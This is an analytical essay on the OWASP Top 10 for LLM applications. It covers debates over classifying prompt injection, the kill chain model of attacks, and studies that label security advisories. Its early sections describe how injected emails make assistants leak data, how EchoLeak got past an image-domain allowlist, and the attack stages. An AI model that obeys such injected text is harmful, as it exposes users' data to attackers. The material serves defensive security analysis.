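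His example is an assistant that reads a user's email. In each of three versions, an attacker's email asks the assistant to include a summary of the user's messages in something that reaches the attacker:

- In the first version, the application loads outside images, and the summary leaves in an image's address. The developer should ask the user before loading such images, or allow only a few trusted domains.
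- In the second, the assistant can send email. The developer should make the user approve each outgoing message.
- In the third, the assistant can fetch web pages. The developer could remove that ability, require approval, or let the assistant fetch only addresses that the user supplied.

The injected text is much the same in all three, but each needs its own repair. Thacker says some companies see "prompt injection" in several reports and reject all but one as duplicates, so researchers lose their rewards and real vulnerabilities can go unfixed. He wants report titles that identify the bug, such as "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent". Thacker acknowledges that he has money at stake, but the argument about repairs holds regardless.

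EchoLeak is close to his first version. It supports his claim that the application matters, but it also shows that one of his fixes can fail. Microsoft already restricted images to approved domains, and the attacker got around the restriction through a service on the approved list.

Thacker makes an exception for applications whose purpose is to make a judgement, and accepts that prompt injection is a vulnerability in itself there. For example, an AI system might read security logs and raise an alert when it detects an attack. An attacker who can write text into the logs may be able to make the model conclude that nothing is wrong. This would work even if the system had no excessive permissions, and a person could catch the error only by reviewing every alert, which would defeat the purpose of the system.

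In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, Daniel Miessler (2025) replied to his friend Thacker that a vulnerability doesn't need to have a patch. Miessler compares an LLM application to the Pope, whose role requires him to walk close to crowds of thousands. This makes the Pope vulnerable, even though his guards have to accept the risk. Similarly, an application that takes instructions in human language is open to hostile ones, and its owner should include that in any estimate of the total risk.

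Miessler's second argument is that prompt injection should be called a vulnerability for consistency, since SQL injection also comes from mixing commands with data and everybody calls it a vulnerability. He also worries that people who call prompt injection an unavoidable part of using LLMs will stop looking for alternatives, such as cryptographically signed instructions or hardware that keeps instructions and data apart.

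The comparison with SQL injection supports Miessler's argument less than it seems to. A developer who leaves SQL injection in a program has failed to use an available fix, but Miessler acknowledges in a note that human language offers no equivalent fix. The developer of an LLM application inherits the flaw from the model but can choose what to connect to the model.

Separating the weakness that all LLMs share from the vulnerability in a particular application resolves much of the dispute. Miessler is right that the weakness adds risk to every application that reads untrusted text. In the email assistant, the weakness is usually exploitable because a control is missing, and Thacker wants companies to fix that. Miessler also agrees that a bug bounty report should demonstrate a specific attack and its impact, because bounty programmes exist to fix specific problems.

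A third view is that prompt injection is a weakness to design around. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that every available protection lowers the probability of a successful injection, but none eliminates it. Schneider (2026) reports in *From LLM to agentic AI* that the Center for Internet Security compares the technique to attacks that abuse a system's legitimate capabilities rather than a flaw in its code. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, told ReversingLabs that in 2023 prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, something developers could mostly avoid with enough care, but that he now considers it unavoidable.

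Neither Thacker nor Miessler discusses OWASP's ranking, but their views would lead to different lists. Miessler's view supports keeping prompt injection as a separate entry, near the top if it adds as much risk as he believes. Under Thacker's, most findings would move to the entry for the missing control, usually Excessive Agency or Improper Output Handling, leaving a small prompt injection entry for cases like the log reader. On the third view, OWASP could describe prompt injection once, as a condition all applications share, and refer to it wherever it matters.

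The removal test partly supports the third option, since injected text is only one of several triggers for most of the entries it affects. However, a shared condition in an introduction is easy to skip, and a newcomer who read only the ten titles would miss the main way LLM applications differ from older software. OWASP could keep the prompt injection entry and ask testers to name the missing control alongside it. A report on EchoLeak would then read "Prompt Injection, through automatic loading of outside images", and Microsoft would know where to start fixing it.

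### Injection as the first stage of a longer attack

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, think the term "prompt injection" now covers too much. They note that people first used it in 2022 for tricks that changed a chatbot's reply, but now apply it to almost any attack on an LLM application. They propose the name "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware, and divide an attack into seven stages, a sequence known in security as a kill chain. A defender can try to break the chain at any stage.

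1. *Initial access*: the attacker gets hostile text into the model's input. This is the only stage that Brodt and colleagues call prompt injection.
2. *Privilege escalation*: the attacker gets the model to do something that its training or instructions forbid, which is known as jailbreaking.
3. *Reconnaissance*: the injected prompt makes the model gather information about the system it is in.
4. *Persistence*: the attacker plants text in the assistant's memory or document store, so that it returns in later sessions.
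5. *Command and control*: the attacker sends further instructions to the compromised assistant.
6. *Lateral movement*: the attack spreads to other applications or other people.
7. *Actions on objective*: the attacker steals data, makes an unauthorised payment or does whatever else the attack was for.

Brodt and colleagues apply this to 36 prominent studies and incidents. They report at least 21 attacks that pass through four or more stages in their abstract, but at least 15 in their introduction. They also find that attacks grew from three stages to five over about three years. Because the sample consists of prominent cases, including research demonstrations, it is better evidence of what attackers can do than of what they usually do.

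According to Respan, OWASP treats jailbreaking as a kind of direct prompt injection. Brodt and colleagues separate the two, using "injection" for getting the attacker's text in front of the model and "jailbreaking" for overcoming the model's refusal to act on it. An attack may not need jailbreaking if the injected text asks for something the model would do anyway, such as summarising a document.

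The stages also show why one attack can fall under several entries. Reconnaissance may expose hidden context, persistence may involve poisoned data, and the final stage may disclose sensitive information. A tester could record these as steps in one sequence, but OWASP's list ranks them as separate risks. The LLM list has no separate entry for command and control or for lateral movement. OWASP refers readers to its agentic list for models that can call tools and carry memory between sessions, and many attacks of this kind probably belong there.

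The kill chain could replace or expand LLM01, but it could not replace the whole list, because it covers only deliberate attacks that work through prompts. It leaves out accidental model errors, agents that run up a bill in a loop, and developers who give a tool meant only for reading permission to delete. Brodt and colleagues also exclude conventional software exploits, even when the result is the same. They offer the kill chain as an aid to thinking and accept that attackers may skip or combine stages.

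### Planning for a model that attackers can fool

The 2026 edition comes close to treating prompt injection as a condition common to all the entries. According to Mend.io and ReversingLabs, the project leads open by telling readers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools it. ReversingLabs says the leads apply this advice to all ten entries. In OWASP's announcement, Wilson calls for enforceable controls over what AI systems can "access, decide and do".

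In practice, this mostly means limiting what the model can do. According to Respan's summary of Excessive Agency, ordinary trusted code should hold the credentials and make any changes, with the fewest permissions each operation needs, and a separate program with fixed rules should check privileged requests when they run. Dave Hayes of the login software company FusionAuth adds, in ReversingLabs, that credentials should expire quickly and be easy to revoke. A company can enforce such limits exactly, even though it can't predict what the model will do. A manipulated agent does much less damage if it can reach only one customer record than if it can reach the whole database.

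Hayes says the previous edition still offered some hope of a model that would resist manipulation, and sees the new edition's opening as a sign that the field is maturing. The change is partly one of emphasis, since version 1.1 already gave similar advice in 2023, but OWASP now begins with this advice and applies it across the list.

Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, agrees with the principle but expects companies to respond by adding more gates and approval steps. He argues that reviewers can inspect ordinary software before release but can't approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because it produces new behaviour every time it runs. He would rather invest in detecting failures quickly, finding their cause and letting the system adapt. He also thinks restricting an agent too tightly would stop it from repairing its own security gaps.

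His objection is stronger against approval steps than against limits on access. A login that can only read email blocks every attempt to send it, including attempts that no reviewer foresaw. Detection also comes too late to undo some kinds of harm. In EchoLeak, the employee saw nothing unusual, and a company that noticed the leak the next day could not have taken its data back.

The advice fits the removal test well, because limiting permissions protects against a model's own mistakes as well as injected text. It also makes OWASP's order look a little odd, because the 2026 list starts with prompt injection, which OWASP tells developers to assume will happen, and ends with Improper Output Handling, which covers one of the main controls that failed in EchoLeak. However, an awareness list might reasonably put prompt injection first so that readers understand why they need the controls.

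Containment works best when the harm comes from an action that the surrounding software can block. It is much less useful for Thacker's log reader, which can only raise an alert or stay silent. A company could run a second detection system that doesn't depend on the model, or have people check a sample of the logs, but some attacks would still get through.

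## How much the entries overlap when real cases are sorted

EchoLeak is a famous attack and may fall under more entries than an ordinary vulnerability. One team sorted 100 advisories about open-source software into OWASP's entries, and another sorted several thousand public incident records. Both found a lot of overlap, but overlap can mean two different things.

An attack can involve several entries in sequence, as EchoLeak did. Each label describes a different step, so a person who understands the case could list them all. In other cases, two definitions fit the same step. When MITRE's joke-telling agent prints the secret token from its system prompt, that is both Hidden Context Exposure and Sensitive Information Disclosure, so two careful people could file it differently.

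A tester can record a sequence as several entries in order, but when two definitions cover the same fact, OWASP has to rewrite the definitions or merge the entries.

### One hundred advisories, labelled twice

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched GitHub's public database of security advisories. Each advisory warns developers that certain versions of a software package have a vulnerability. Searching advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", they found 295 matching advisories, affecting 133 packages.

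A keyword search also catches software that has little to do with language models, so the team read each package's documentation. They judged that 84 packages exist to run or coordinate LLMs, and these account for 226 advisories. Another 16, such as the vector database Milvus, are general tools that often appear in LLM systems, and they account for 34 advisories. The team excluded the other 33 packages and drew 100 advisories at random from the remaining 260.

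Two of the researchers then independently labelled all 100 advisories against the 2025 list, following a detailed guideline the team had written. They could assign an advisory to several entries, or mark it "miscellaneous" if none fitted.

The annotators agreed closely. Before they discussed their differences, Cohen's kappa was 0.76 and Gwet's AC1 was 0.95. Both statistics measure agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance alone, but they estimate chance agreement differently. For example, two annotators might decide whether one entry applies to each of 100 advisories, each saying yes ten times and giving the same answer 96 times. Under kappa, they would be expected to agree on 82 of the 100 by chance, which gives (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.78. Under AC1, expected chance agreement is only 18 of the 100, which gives 0.95. The two published figures are therefore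 compatible with annotators who agreed on nearly every yes-or-no decision, on a list where most entries apply to few advisories.

The Cloud Security Alliance warns about the reverse case, in which a classifier that is right 85% of the time has a kappa of only 0.4 because the categories are so uneven. It adds that an overall score can hide errors at the boundaries between categories. This also applies here, since Shifat and colleagues don't report agreement separately for each entry.

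The table shows how often the annotators used each entry, and which other entry they most often assigned to the same advisory.

| Entry | Advisories | Most frequent companion |
|---|---|---|
| LLM03:2025 Supply Chain | 44 | Excessive Agency (12) |
| LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency | 20 | Supply Chain (12) |
| LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection | 18 | Improper Output Handling and Excessive Agency (10 each) |
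| LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure | 17 | Supply Chain (8) |
| LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption | 17 | Sensitive Information Disclosure and Data and Model Poisoning (2 each) |
| LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling | 12 | Prompt Injection (10) |
| LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning | 7 | Supply Chain and Unbounded Consumption (2 each) |
| LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 1 | None |
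| LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage | 0 | – |
| LLM09:2025 Misinformation | 0 | – |

Thirty-seven of the 100 advisories had multiple labels, and 63 had one. Some of those 63 must have been labelled "miscellaneous", because the 100 advisories carry only 136 entry labels. If all 63 had an entry, 73 labels would be left for the 37 multi-label advisories, which is fewer than two each. Shifat and colleagues do not give the number of miscellaneous advisories, but counting the pairs as well puts it at roughly 14 to 19. On these figures, fewer than half of the advisories, between 44 and 49, fitted exactly one entry.

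### Which entries occur together

Shifat and colleagues publish a matrix of how often each pair of entries occurs together. A simple way to measure overlap is to divide the number of advisories that have both entries by the number that have at least one. Prompt Injection has 18 advisories and Improper Output Handling has 12, with 10 in common. So 20 advisories have at least one of the two, and the overlap is 10/20, or 50%.

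Two common entries will sometimes apply to the same advisory by chance, so the last column shows the number of shared advisories expected if the two labels were unrelated.

| Pair | Both | At least one | Overlap | Expected by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection and Improper Output Handling | 10 | 20 | 50% | 2.2 |
| Prompt Injection and Excessive Agency | 10 | 28 | 36% | 3.6 |
| Improper Output Handling and Excessive Agency | 8 | 24 | 33% | 2.4 |
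| Supply Chain and Excessive Agency | 12 | 52 | 23% | 8.8 |
| Supply Chain and Sensitive Information Disclosure | 8 | 53 | 15% | 7.5 |
| Supply Chain and Prompt Injection | 6 | 56 | 11% | 7.9 |

Supply Chain and Excessive Agency are the most frequent pair. They occur together 12 times, only slightly more than the nine or so expected by chance for two labels this common. Shifat and colleagues interpret the pairing as a sign that integration weaknesses become more severe when a system can execute commands. That may be true, but the matrix doesn't measure severity.

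Prompt Injection, Improper Output Handling and Excessive Agency, however, often occur together. Each pair appears about three to five times as often as expected by chance, and seven advisories have all three labels. Only one of the 12 output-handling cases involved neither of the other two entries. Ten advisories have both the injection and output-handling labels, which is most of the 12 output-handling cases but just over half of the 18 injection cases. With so few advisories, the true share of output-handling cases that also involve injection could be anywhere from about half to nearly all.

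One of the seven, GitHub advisory GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf, shows how several labels can apply to one vulnerability. An attacker writes text that influences the arguments the model passes to a tool. The application does not check those arguments properly and forwards them to an interface that executes commands. The annotators can identify the injected text, the inadequate check and the tool's excessive power separately. They found the same route in a second advisory, for a different product that connects models to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol.

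This overlap is sequential, and it causes trouble mainly when someone has to choose a single entry. Together, the three entries cover 29 advisories. An analyst who gave each advisory only one of the three labels could name the first step in the sequence, which is how Microsoft's triage team might read a report titled "prompt injection", or the last thing that went wrong, as Thacker prefers.

| Entry | All labels | First step only | Last step only |
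|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 18 | 18 | 5 |
| Improper Output Handling | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| Excessive Agency | 20 | 9 | 20 |

Prompt Injection is either the most common of the three categories or nearly the rarest, depending on which of two labeling rules is used, and OWASP's list does not specify one. Few incidents are labeled Improper Output Handling under either rule because it sits in the middle of the sequence, so anyone who gives each incident only one label will tend to undercount it.

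Unbounded Consumption overlaps less with other entries. At least 13 of its 17 cases fell under no other entry, which makes sense because the flaw is often a missing limit.

### Supply chain labels and the choice of database

The 44 Supply Chain labels are probably due in part to where the cases came from. GitHub's database covers packages that other people install. For a company that uses such a package, any flaw in it comes from a supplier, so on a broad reading all 100 advisories are supply chain problems, though the package's maintainers would call the same flaw a bug in their code.

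OWASP's wording allows the broad reading. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* describes code flaws and dependencies as the traditional concern and extends it to third-party models and data. The 2023 version, *LLM05*, listed flaws in traditional third-party packages as its first example. The short definition that Shifat and colleagues print is narrower. It refers to "compromised" models, data, tools and dependencies, a term that doesn't fit a package that is vulnerable only because its author made a programming mistake.

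The annotators seem to have used the broad reading at least some of the time. Nine advisories in the sample cite CWE-78, in which a program builds an operating-system command from unchecked input, and all nine have the Supply Chain label. Shifat and colleagues attribute these to command injection introduced by third-party LLM integrations. But only five of the 11 advisories that cite CWE-77, the more general form of the same flaw, have the label. The difference presumably depends on each package's role in a larger system, since the flaw itself can hardly explain it. Another pair of annotators might have judged those roles differently.

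The choice of database may also explain why two entries, System Prompt Leakage and Misinformation, have no cases. Shifat and colleagues suggest that this reflects limits in reporting. Lambros explains such gaps more fully in RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026). CVE, the main public list of known vulnerabilities, records specific flaws in specific versions of products. Prompt injection often has no version number, no patch and no vendor who agrees that anything is broken. GitHub's advisories likewise list the affected package and versions. A false answer or a leaked system prompt usually belongs to one company's application, so there may be no package to report, and the lack of cases is poor evidence that these failures are rare.

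However, the database does not account for most of the overlap. Without the Supply Chain labels, between 18 and 28 of the 100 advisories still have at least two entries. A sample of deployed applications would probably contain fewer supply chain cases and more leaks and false answers, but nobody knows whether the entries would overlap more or less overall.

### One flaw under several entries

The advisories also cite CWE records, so the two systems could be compared on the same cases. The full set of 295 advisories cites 99 types of flaw. Code injection is the most common with 24 citations, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization with 22 each. Deserialization means rebuilding a program's data from a stored file, and an attacker who controls the file can sometimes make the program run code. Cross-site scripting, access to files outside the permitted folder, and missing limits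 on resources are also among the ten most cited.

All of these flaws are older than LLMs. Shifat and colleagues found no evidence of a new class of code-level weakness specific to LLM systems. This finding depends partly on how people fill in advisories, since they may choose a familiar CWE number over a new one such as CWE-1427. But it agrees with MITRE's collection for AI products, which consists mostly of general software flaws.

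A single CWE record can correspond to several OWASP entries. The 11 advisories that cite command injection (CWE-77) have 22 OWASP labels, an average of two each. Eight of the labels are Excessive Agency, five are Supply Chain, five are Prompt Injection, and four are Improper Output Handling. CWE has one name for the developer's mistake, while the OWASP labels describe how an attacker reaches it and what the system lets the attacker do next.

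Shifat and colleagues think this makes the two systems complementary. Their main example is an advisory for spacy-llm, a package that connects language models to text-processing software. The advisory correctly cites code injection, because an attacker can get the package to execute code hidden in a template. The CWE number doesn't show that the attack runs through prompt templates and model-generated content. GitHub's advisories have no field for that information either, so the researchers had to work out the LLM's role by hand.

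Their results differ a good deal from the mapping that Singh and colleagues built by comparing definitions. Both connect Prompt Injection with command injection and cross-site scripting. But the advisories labelled Excessive Agency mostly cite command injection rather than a missing authorisation check, and those labelled Data and Model Poisoning most often cite unsafe deserialization. The Supply Chain advisories cite 37 types of flaw, most often operating-system command injection, whereas Singh and colleagues listed two.

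The Supply Chain category is broad, which supports the earlier complaint that its title identifies a component but not the problem. A developer who receives a Supply Chain finding may have to look for a missing password check, an unsafe file format or a badly built database query.

### Thousands of incidents and one reviewer

Lambros and Wilson labelled a much larger set of 6,639 incident records from CVE, GitHub's advisories, OSV (another database of open-source vulnerabilities) and AIAAIC (a public collection of AI incidents and controversies). Of these, 6,297 concern security and 342 concern harm from AI systems.

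Three language models sorted the incidents by voting on which of 20 candidate entries each one belonged to. The candidates were the ten existing entries and ten others, such as Persistent Memory Poisoning. Each incident in the labelled corpus has only one entry, even if several could apply.

To check the models, the project's author, working alone, labelled 1,200 incidents as a gold set, or answer key. The author chose a label for each incident without seeing the models' votes, then looked at the votes and made a final decision.

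The gold set provided estimates of each entry's precision, the share of incidents filed under it that belonged there. Precision ranged from 93% for the best entry down to 31% for Hidden Context Exposure and 13% for Vector and Embedding Weaknesses.

Lambros and Wilson attribute the low precision for Hidden Context Exposure to its frequent appearance alongside prompt injection. Both labels can be correct in such cases, but a classifier that must choose one will look wrong half the time. The low precision is therefore partly a result of sequential overlap.

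Vector and Embedding Weaknesses probably has a different problem. Its title names a component, so a classifier may file any flaw in a vector database there, even an ordinary one like a missing login. The GitHub sample offers some support for this. Shifat and colleagues searched for vector databases by name, yet their annotators used the entry only once in 100 advisories.

The reviewer first labeled each incident without seeing the models' votes, and this label differed from the models' consensus in about 900 of the 1,200 incidents (a rate of 0.75). In the final labels, the reviewer overrode the consensus in 553 incidents. The reviewer therefore switched to the consensus label in at least about 350 incidents.

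Lambros and Wilson attribute these rates to ambiguous categories. The changes of mind fit that explanation, since a person may well accept a second label that is as defensible as the first. They also fit a simpler explanation, that seeing three models agree is persuasive. Some disagreements may also be mistakes by the models.

The models' error rate depends on incidents that belong to no entry, such as facial recognition that misidentifies someone. The reviewer put about 38% of the gold set in this "out of scope" group. Lambros and Wilson state that the models' consensus put 2,394 incidents out of scope, but elsewhere they state that the base classifier assigns every incident to an entry. They may be describing two separate rounds of labelling, because they publish the classifier's labels and the three models' votes in different files. The gold set is public and records the first label, the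 consensus and the final decision separately, so anyone can check.

If the consensus could never be "out of scope", about 456 of the 553 overrides would be incidents that the reviewer removed from the list altogether, leaving fewer than 100 disputes over which entry was right. If the consensus could use that label, many more of the overrides might be disputes of this kind.

The disagreement at first reading is harder to attribute to out-of-scope incidents. Even if the reviewer and the models disagreed about all 456 of them, about 444 disagreements would remain among the 744 incidents that belong to an entry. The published rates therefore imply a disagreement rate of at least about 60% for those 744 incidents.

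In a first attempt to find a stronger classifier, four other language models relabelled the gold set, but all did worse than the original labels. They scored between 0.69 and 0.74 on balanced accuracy, a measure on which guessing gives about 0.5, while the original labels scored 0.86. A stronger classifier might still help. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so the comparison doesn't show how a current model would do.

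The larger weakness is that one person labeled the gold set. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), which used a panel of five models to label its data, warns that a lone annotator can introduce a consistent personal bias as large as the differences a study is meant to measure. If the reviewer has an unusual idea of what counts as Hidden Context Exposure, every precision figure for that entry reflects it. Lambros and Wilson call the single reviewer their central limitation and want a second person to label the gold set independently.

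### Why people agreed in one study and not in the other

Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.76 with OWASP's entries, while a reviewer and three models disagreed three times out of four. Subject matter can't fully explain the difference, because both datasets include GitHub advisories and nearly 95% of the labelled incident corpus concerns security.

The labelling rules explain much of the difference in agreement. Shifat and colleagues allowed several entries per advisory, so when a case involved injected text, an unchecked command and an overpowered tool, both annotators could list all three and agree completely. In the incident corpus, one labeller might choose Prompt Injection and another Excessive Agency for the same case, which would count as a disagreement even if they understood the attack the same way.

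The GitHub sample also contained almost no cases of the difficult entries. It had one case of Vector and Embedding Weaknesses and none of System Prompt Leakage, the predecessor of Hidden Context Exposure. It also had no cases of Misinformation, which Lambros and Wilson found hard to separate from two other candidates. The high kappa shows that people can apply the remaining entries consistently to software packages, but it is not evidence about the entries with the worst results in the incident corpus.

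The labellers of the corpus also chose from 20 candidates, including some that OWASP later merged into broader entries. A dispute between a narrow candidate and the broader entry that absorbed it would not arise with the published list, so the disagreement rate probably overstates the ambiguity of the final ten.

Shared instructions can also greatly improve agreement. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of malicious web requests, security experts' scores at first agreed poorly, with pairwise kappas between 0.22 and 0.41. After the experts calibrated their scoring, the kappas rose to between 0.93 and 0.97. A fourth expert who rechecked the scores also agreed well with them, so the improvement probably reflected more than a private understanding among the first three. Those experts were scoring on a scale rather than choosing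 OWASP entries, but shared instructions likely help with both tasks. Shifat and colleagues' annotators worked from a detailed guideline that they had helped to write. A company's testers usually have only OWASP's text, so they may agree less.

The GitHub study is better evidence that a single attack can involve several entries, because its annotators agreed on the labels and the three entries that occur together most often match the steps of a known attack. The incident corpus better shows that some definitions cover the same cases, although its results also reflect forced choices, model errors and one reviewer's habits. Hidden Context Exposure involves both kinds of overlap, which are hard to separate. An attacker who extracts a system prompt and then uses it in an injection has taken two steps, which a tester can record in order. But if the prompt contains a password, exposing it is also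 Sensitive Information Disclosure, and the order of the steps doesn't determine which of those two entries the exposure belongs under.

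## Entries that were split, merged or renamed

The 2025 edition gave the system prompt its own entry, which overlaps with the one on sensitive information. It also added an entry for vector databases, moved part of Model Theft into another category and dropped the entry on plugins. Each change is defensible, but it is hard to find one rule that explains all four.

### System prompts and other hidden text

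The description of System Prompt Leakage (LLM07:2025) plays down the risk named in its title. OWASP warns developers not to rely on the prompt's secrecy and says that disclosure of the prompt is not the real risk. An attacker who never sees the exact wording can still work out most of the rules by watching how the application responds.

On this account, the risk comes from what the developer put in the prompt or relied on it to enforce. OWASP's examples involve different mistakes:

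- A prompt contains the credentials for a tool, and an attacker extracts them and uses them elsewhere. This is Sensitive Information Disclosure under any reading.
- A bank's chatbot has a prompt that sets a limit of $5,000 a day on transactions. Learning the limit helps an attacker exceed it only if the bank relies on the model to enforce it. The flaw is a missing check in the bank's software, which is closer to Excessive Agency.
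- A prompt forbids offensive content, outside links and running code. An attacker reads the rules, then uses prompt injection to get past them.

System Prompt Leakage is only partly a case of Sensitive Information Disclosure. However, according to Respan, the 2026 disclosure entry also covers proprietary data, so a company that regards its prompts as proprietary could file every leaked prompt under that entry, including a harmless one.

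Harang calls the 2025 entry "System Prompt Leakage" a decent discussion with a confusing name, because the danger is that developers believe the prompt will stay private. He would publish system prompts. OWASP listed its advice to enforce all security controls outside the model fourth among the remedies, and he wanted it listed first.

The 2026 name, Hidden Context Exposure, doesn't address his complaint, since it still refers to the leak and not to the misplaced trust. It does widen the entry to other text the user can't see, such as descriptions of the tools a model can call and company policies retrieved from a document store. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, an article by Invicti, which sells security testing software, explains that OWASP now treats exposure as something that makes other risks worse. For example, leaked tool descriptions show an attacker what an overpowered agent could do. Severity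 ranges from informational to critical.

This is more accurate than the 2025 title, but it makes the entry harder to justify as a separate risk. If the damage comes through risks covered by other entries, a tester also has to name one of those before anyone can judge how serious the leak is. The best argument for a separate entry is educational. Many new developers probably assume that a system prompt is private, and they could easily miss a warning about it in an entry that also covers training data, logs and response times.

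### An entry named after a database

The second addition in 2025, OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, covers problems in the part of an application that finds documents for the model. The table pairs each of the main problems in this entry with the other entry that fits it best.

| Problem | Other entry that fits |
|---|---|
| A search returns documents belonging to another group of users | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
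| An attacker reconstructs private text from embeddings | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| Someone puts corrupted data in the document store | Data and Model Poisoning |
| A résumé contains hidden instructions to recommend the candidate | Prompt Injection |
| Retrieved sources contradict each other or what the model learned in training | Misinformation, if the answer is wrong |
| Retrieved text makes the model's replies less sympathetic | None |

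OWASP labels the résumé scenario "Data Poisoning", although the hidden text tells the model to ignore its previous instructions. Harang suggests that adding junk data so that the model repeats it is poisoning, while trying to control the output directly and precisely is prompt injection. By that test the résumé is an injection, though he accepts that the distinction is debatable.

The last row comes from a scenario in which a user feels overwhelmed by student debt. The model answers with some sympathy before the developer adds retrieval, but gives only blunt financial advice afterwards. This change may make the product worse, but it is hard to see as a security risk, and it would not fit under any other entry.

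Harang thinks OWASP could split the entry, but he would move its parts to Prompt Injection, Excessive Agency and Supply Chain. He chooses Excessive Agency instead of Sensitive Information Disclosure because he classifies a search that ignores permissions by its faulty authorisation, not by the resulting leak as in the table. He still considers the entry a good one, and advises readers to think of it as "RAG Security" (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation).

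The neighbouring entries grew in 2026, leaving even less that belongs only in this one. According to Respan, Sensitive Information Disclosure lists embeddings and retrieved passages among its channels, and Data and Model Poisoning covers the creation of embeddings and retrieval. OWASP justifies a separate entry on the grounds that these attacks exploit similarity search itself. That fits the reconstruction of private text well, but when a shared database returns another customer's files, the fault is an ordinary missing permission check.

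A better defence is that the team running the document search can usually fix all of these problems. OWASP's remedies are permission checks on the database, validation of incoming documents, review of combined datasets and logs of what the application retrieved. An entry about a component is convenient for that team, even if a tester would file most of the entry's cases elsewhere.

It is unclear whether the entry's scope changed in 2026. Invicti describes it as unchanged, while Respan says it now also covers agents' memories and caches that reuse answers to similar questions. The 2025 text discusses only retrieval-augmented generation, so if Respan is right, the entry has grown.

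### Copying a model and running up its bill

OWASP's 2023 Model Theft entry (*LLM10*) covered any unauthorised copying of a proprietary model, whether by physically stealing it, copying its files, or extracting enough of its parameters to build an equivalent. In 2025 OWASP moved copying through the model's public interface into Unbounded Consumption.

OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* justifies the merger on the grounds that attacks that take a service down, drain its owner's money or clone the model's behaviour all depend on "a common class of security vulnerability". In each case, the application lets users run the model without adequate limits, so a developer who limits requests makes all three attacks harder. The merged entry groups attacks by cause, as critics of harm-based entries would want.

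The three have little in common beyond that missing limit. An attacker who wants to cause an outage or a large bill needs the model to do a lot of computation. Someone copying the model needs informative answers, and may be willing to pay for them and stay within the rules. A cap that protects the service from overload might barely slow the copying. Suppose copying takes 100,000 answers and the service allows each account 1,000 a day. One account would need 100 days, but 100 accounts could finish in a day without exceeding the cap.

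The remedies differ too. Of the 15 in the 2025 entry, about seven limit or monitor use. Three mainly target copying, including a restriction on log-probabilities, the scores that show how likely each possible next word was according to the model. Hiding these scores gives a copier less information per answer but doesn't reduce the bill. Harang doubts that another of the three, watermarking the model's output, helps against copying at all.

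Three more remedies, such as controlling access to model repositories, concern how a company stores and deploys its models. They make sense as defenses against someone copying the model files, but OWASP's examples of the vulnerability no longer include that kind of theft. The entry that fits it best is probably Sensitive Information Disclosure, since the files are proprietary data. One could also argue that the theft of model files is an ordinary computer security problem and doesn't belong on an LLM list.

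The 2026 edition makes the merger look harder to justify. According to Respan, OWASP now defines the entry by cost asymmetry, meaning that an attacker can trigger expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves. That definition suits attacks that cause outages or large bills. But the entry still covers theft through cloning, which fits the definition poorly because the copier's gain doesn't depend on how much the owner spends.

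The OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* lists model exfiltration and resource exhaustion as separate threats, although both work through inputs to a running system. OWASP had more reason to combine them in the Top 10, which is limited to ten entries, than in a catalogue with no length limit.

### What happened to plugins

Insecure Plugin Design, LLM07:2023, covered plugins that accept untrusted input without enough validation or access control. According to Respan, the 2025 list splits this content between Excessive Agency, which covers what a tool may do, and Supply Chain, which covers where the tool came from. Harang confirms the move to Excessive Agency, since the remedies he praises under that entry include narrowly scoped tools and plugins with minimal privileges.

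The old entry also covered plugins that fail to check their input, a flaw that fits neither category. For example, a plugin might run any database command the model writes without checking it. The plugin may come from a trustworthy supplier and need its database access, so neither its origin nor its permissions are at fault. The missing check belongs under Improper Output Handling.

The split therefore gives developers a more precise diagnosis but also more to read. In 2023, a plugin developer could find the main advice in one place, but now has to know that it is spread across at least three entries. The split also causes more cases to receive multiple labels. For example, the GitHub advisory about an application that passed unchecked arguments to a command-running tool would have fitted Insecure Plugin Design well, but it received three labels under the 2025 list.

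In OWASP's favour, the word "plugin" would have become outdated, as developers now also connect models through agent tools and Model Context Protocol servers. The same types of flaw can occur in all of these. But by the same reasoning, OWASP could have distributed the problems of vector databases among other entries. Instead, it gave them their own entry in the same edition.

### Twenty candidates for ten places

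Half of the 20 candidates for the 2026 list were new. According to Lambros and Wilson, OWASP merged four of these, all narrower risks, into existing entries and left the other six off the list while it tracks them.

According to Respan, OWASP folded the four risks into existing categories. Attacks hidden in images or audio joined Prompt Injection, and models passed off as something they are not joined Supply Chain. Fine-tuning that removes a model's safety behaviour went into Data and Model Poisoning, and insecure code written by AI assistants went into Improper Output Handling. OWASP reasoned that thin new categories would have fragmented the list for no gain. Mend.io agrees with the decision.

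Folding one entry into another keeps the list short, but it can make the scope of the combined entry less clear. Insecure code written by a model, for example, fits two entries. OWASP uses Improper Output Handling for unsafe use of a model's output and Misinformation for output that is wrong. Code with a security hole is wrong, and a company that runs it without review is using it unsafely.

The need for a short list is a weaker explanation for the six risks left off, because practitioners ranked two of them highly. Persistent Memory Poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts what an assistant remembers between sessions, came fourth of the 20. Exploitation of tool interfaces that use the Model Context Protocol came seventh. Uncertainty in the vote is unlikely to move either out of the top ten, since Lambros and Wilson give plausible ranges of second to seventh for memory poisoning and fifth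 to ninth for tool exploitation.

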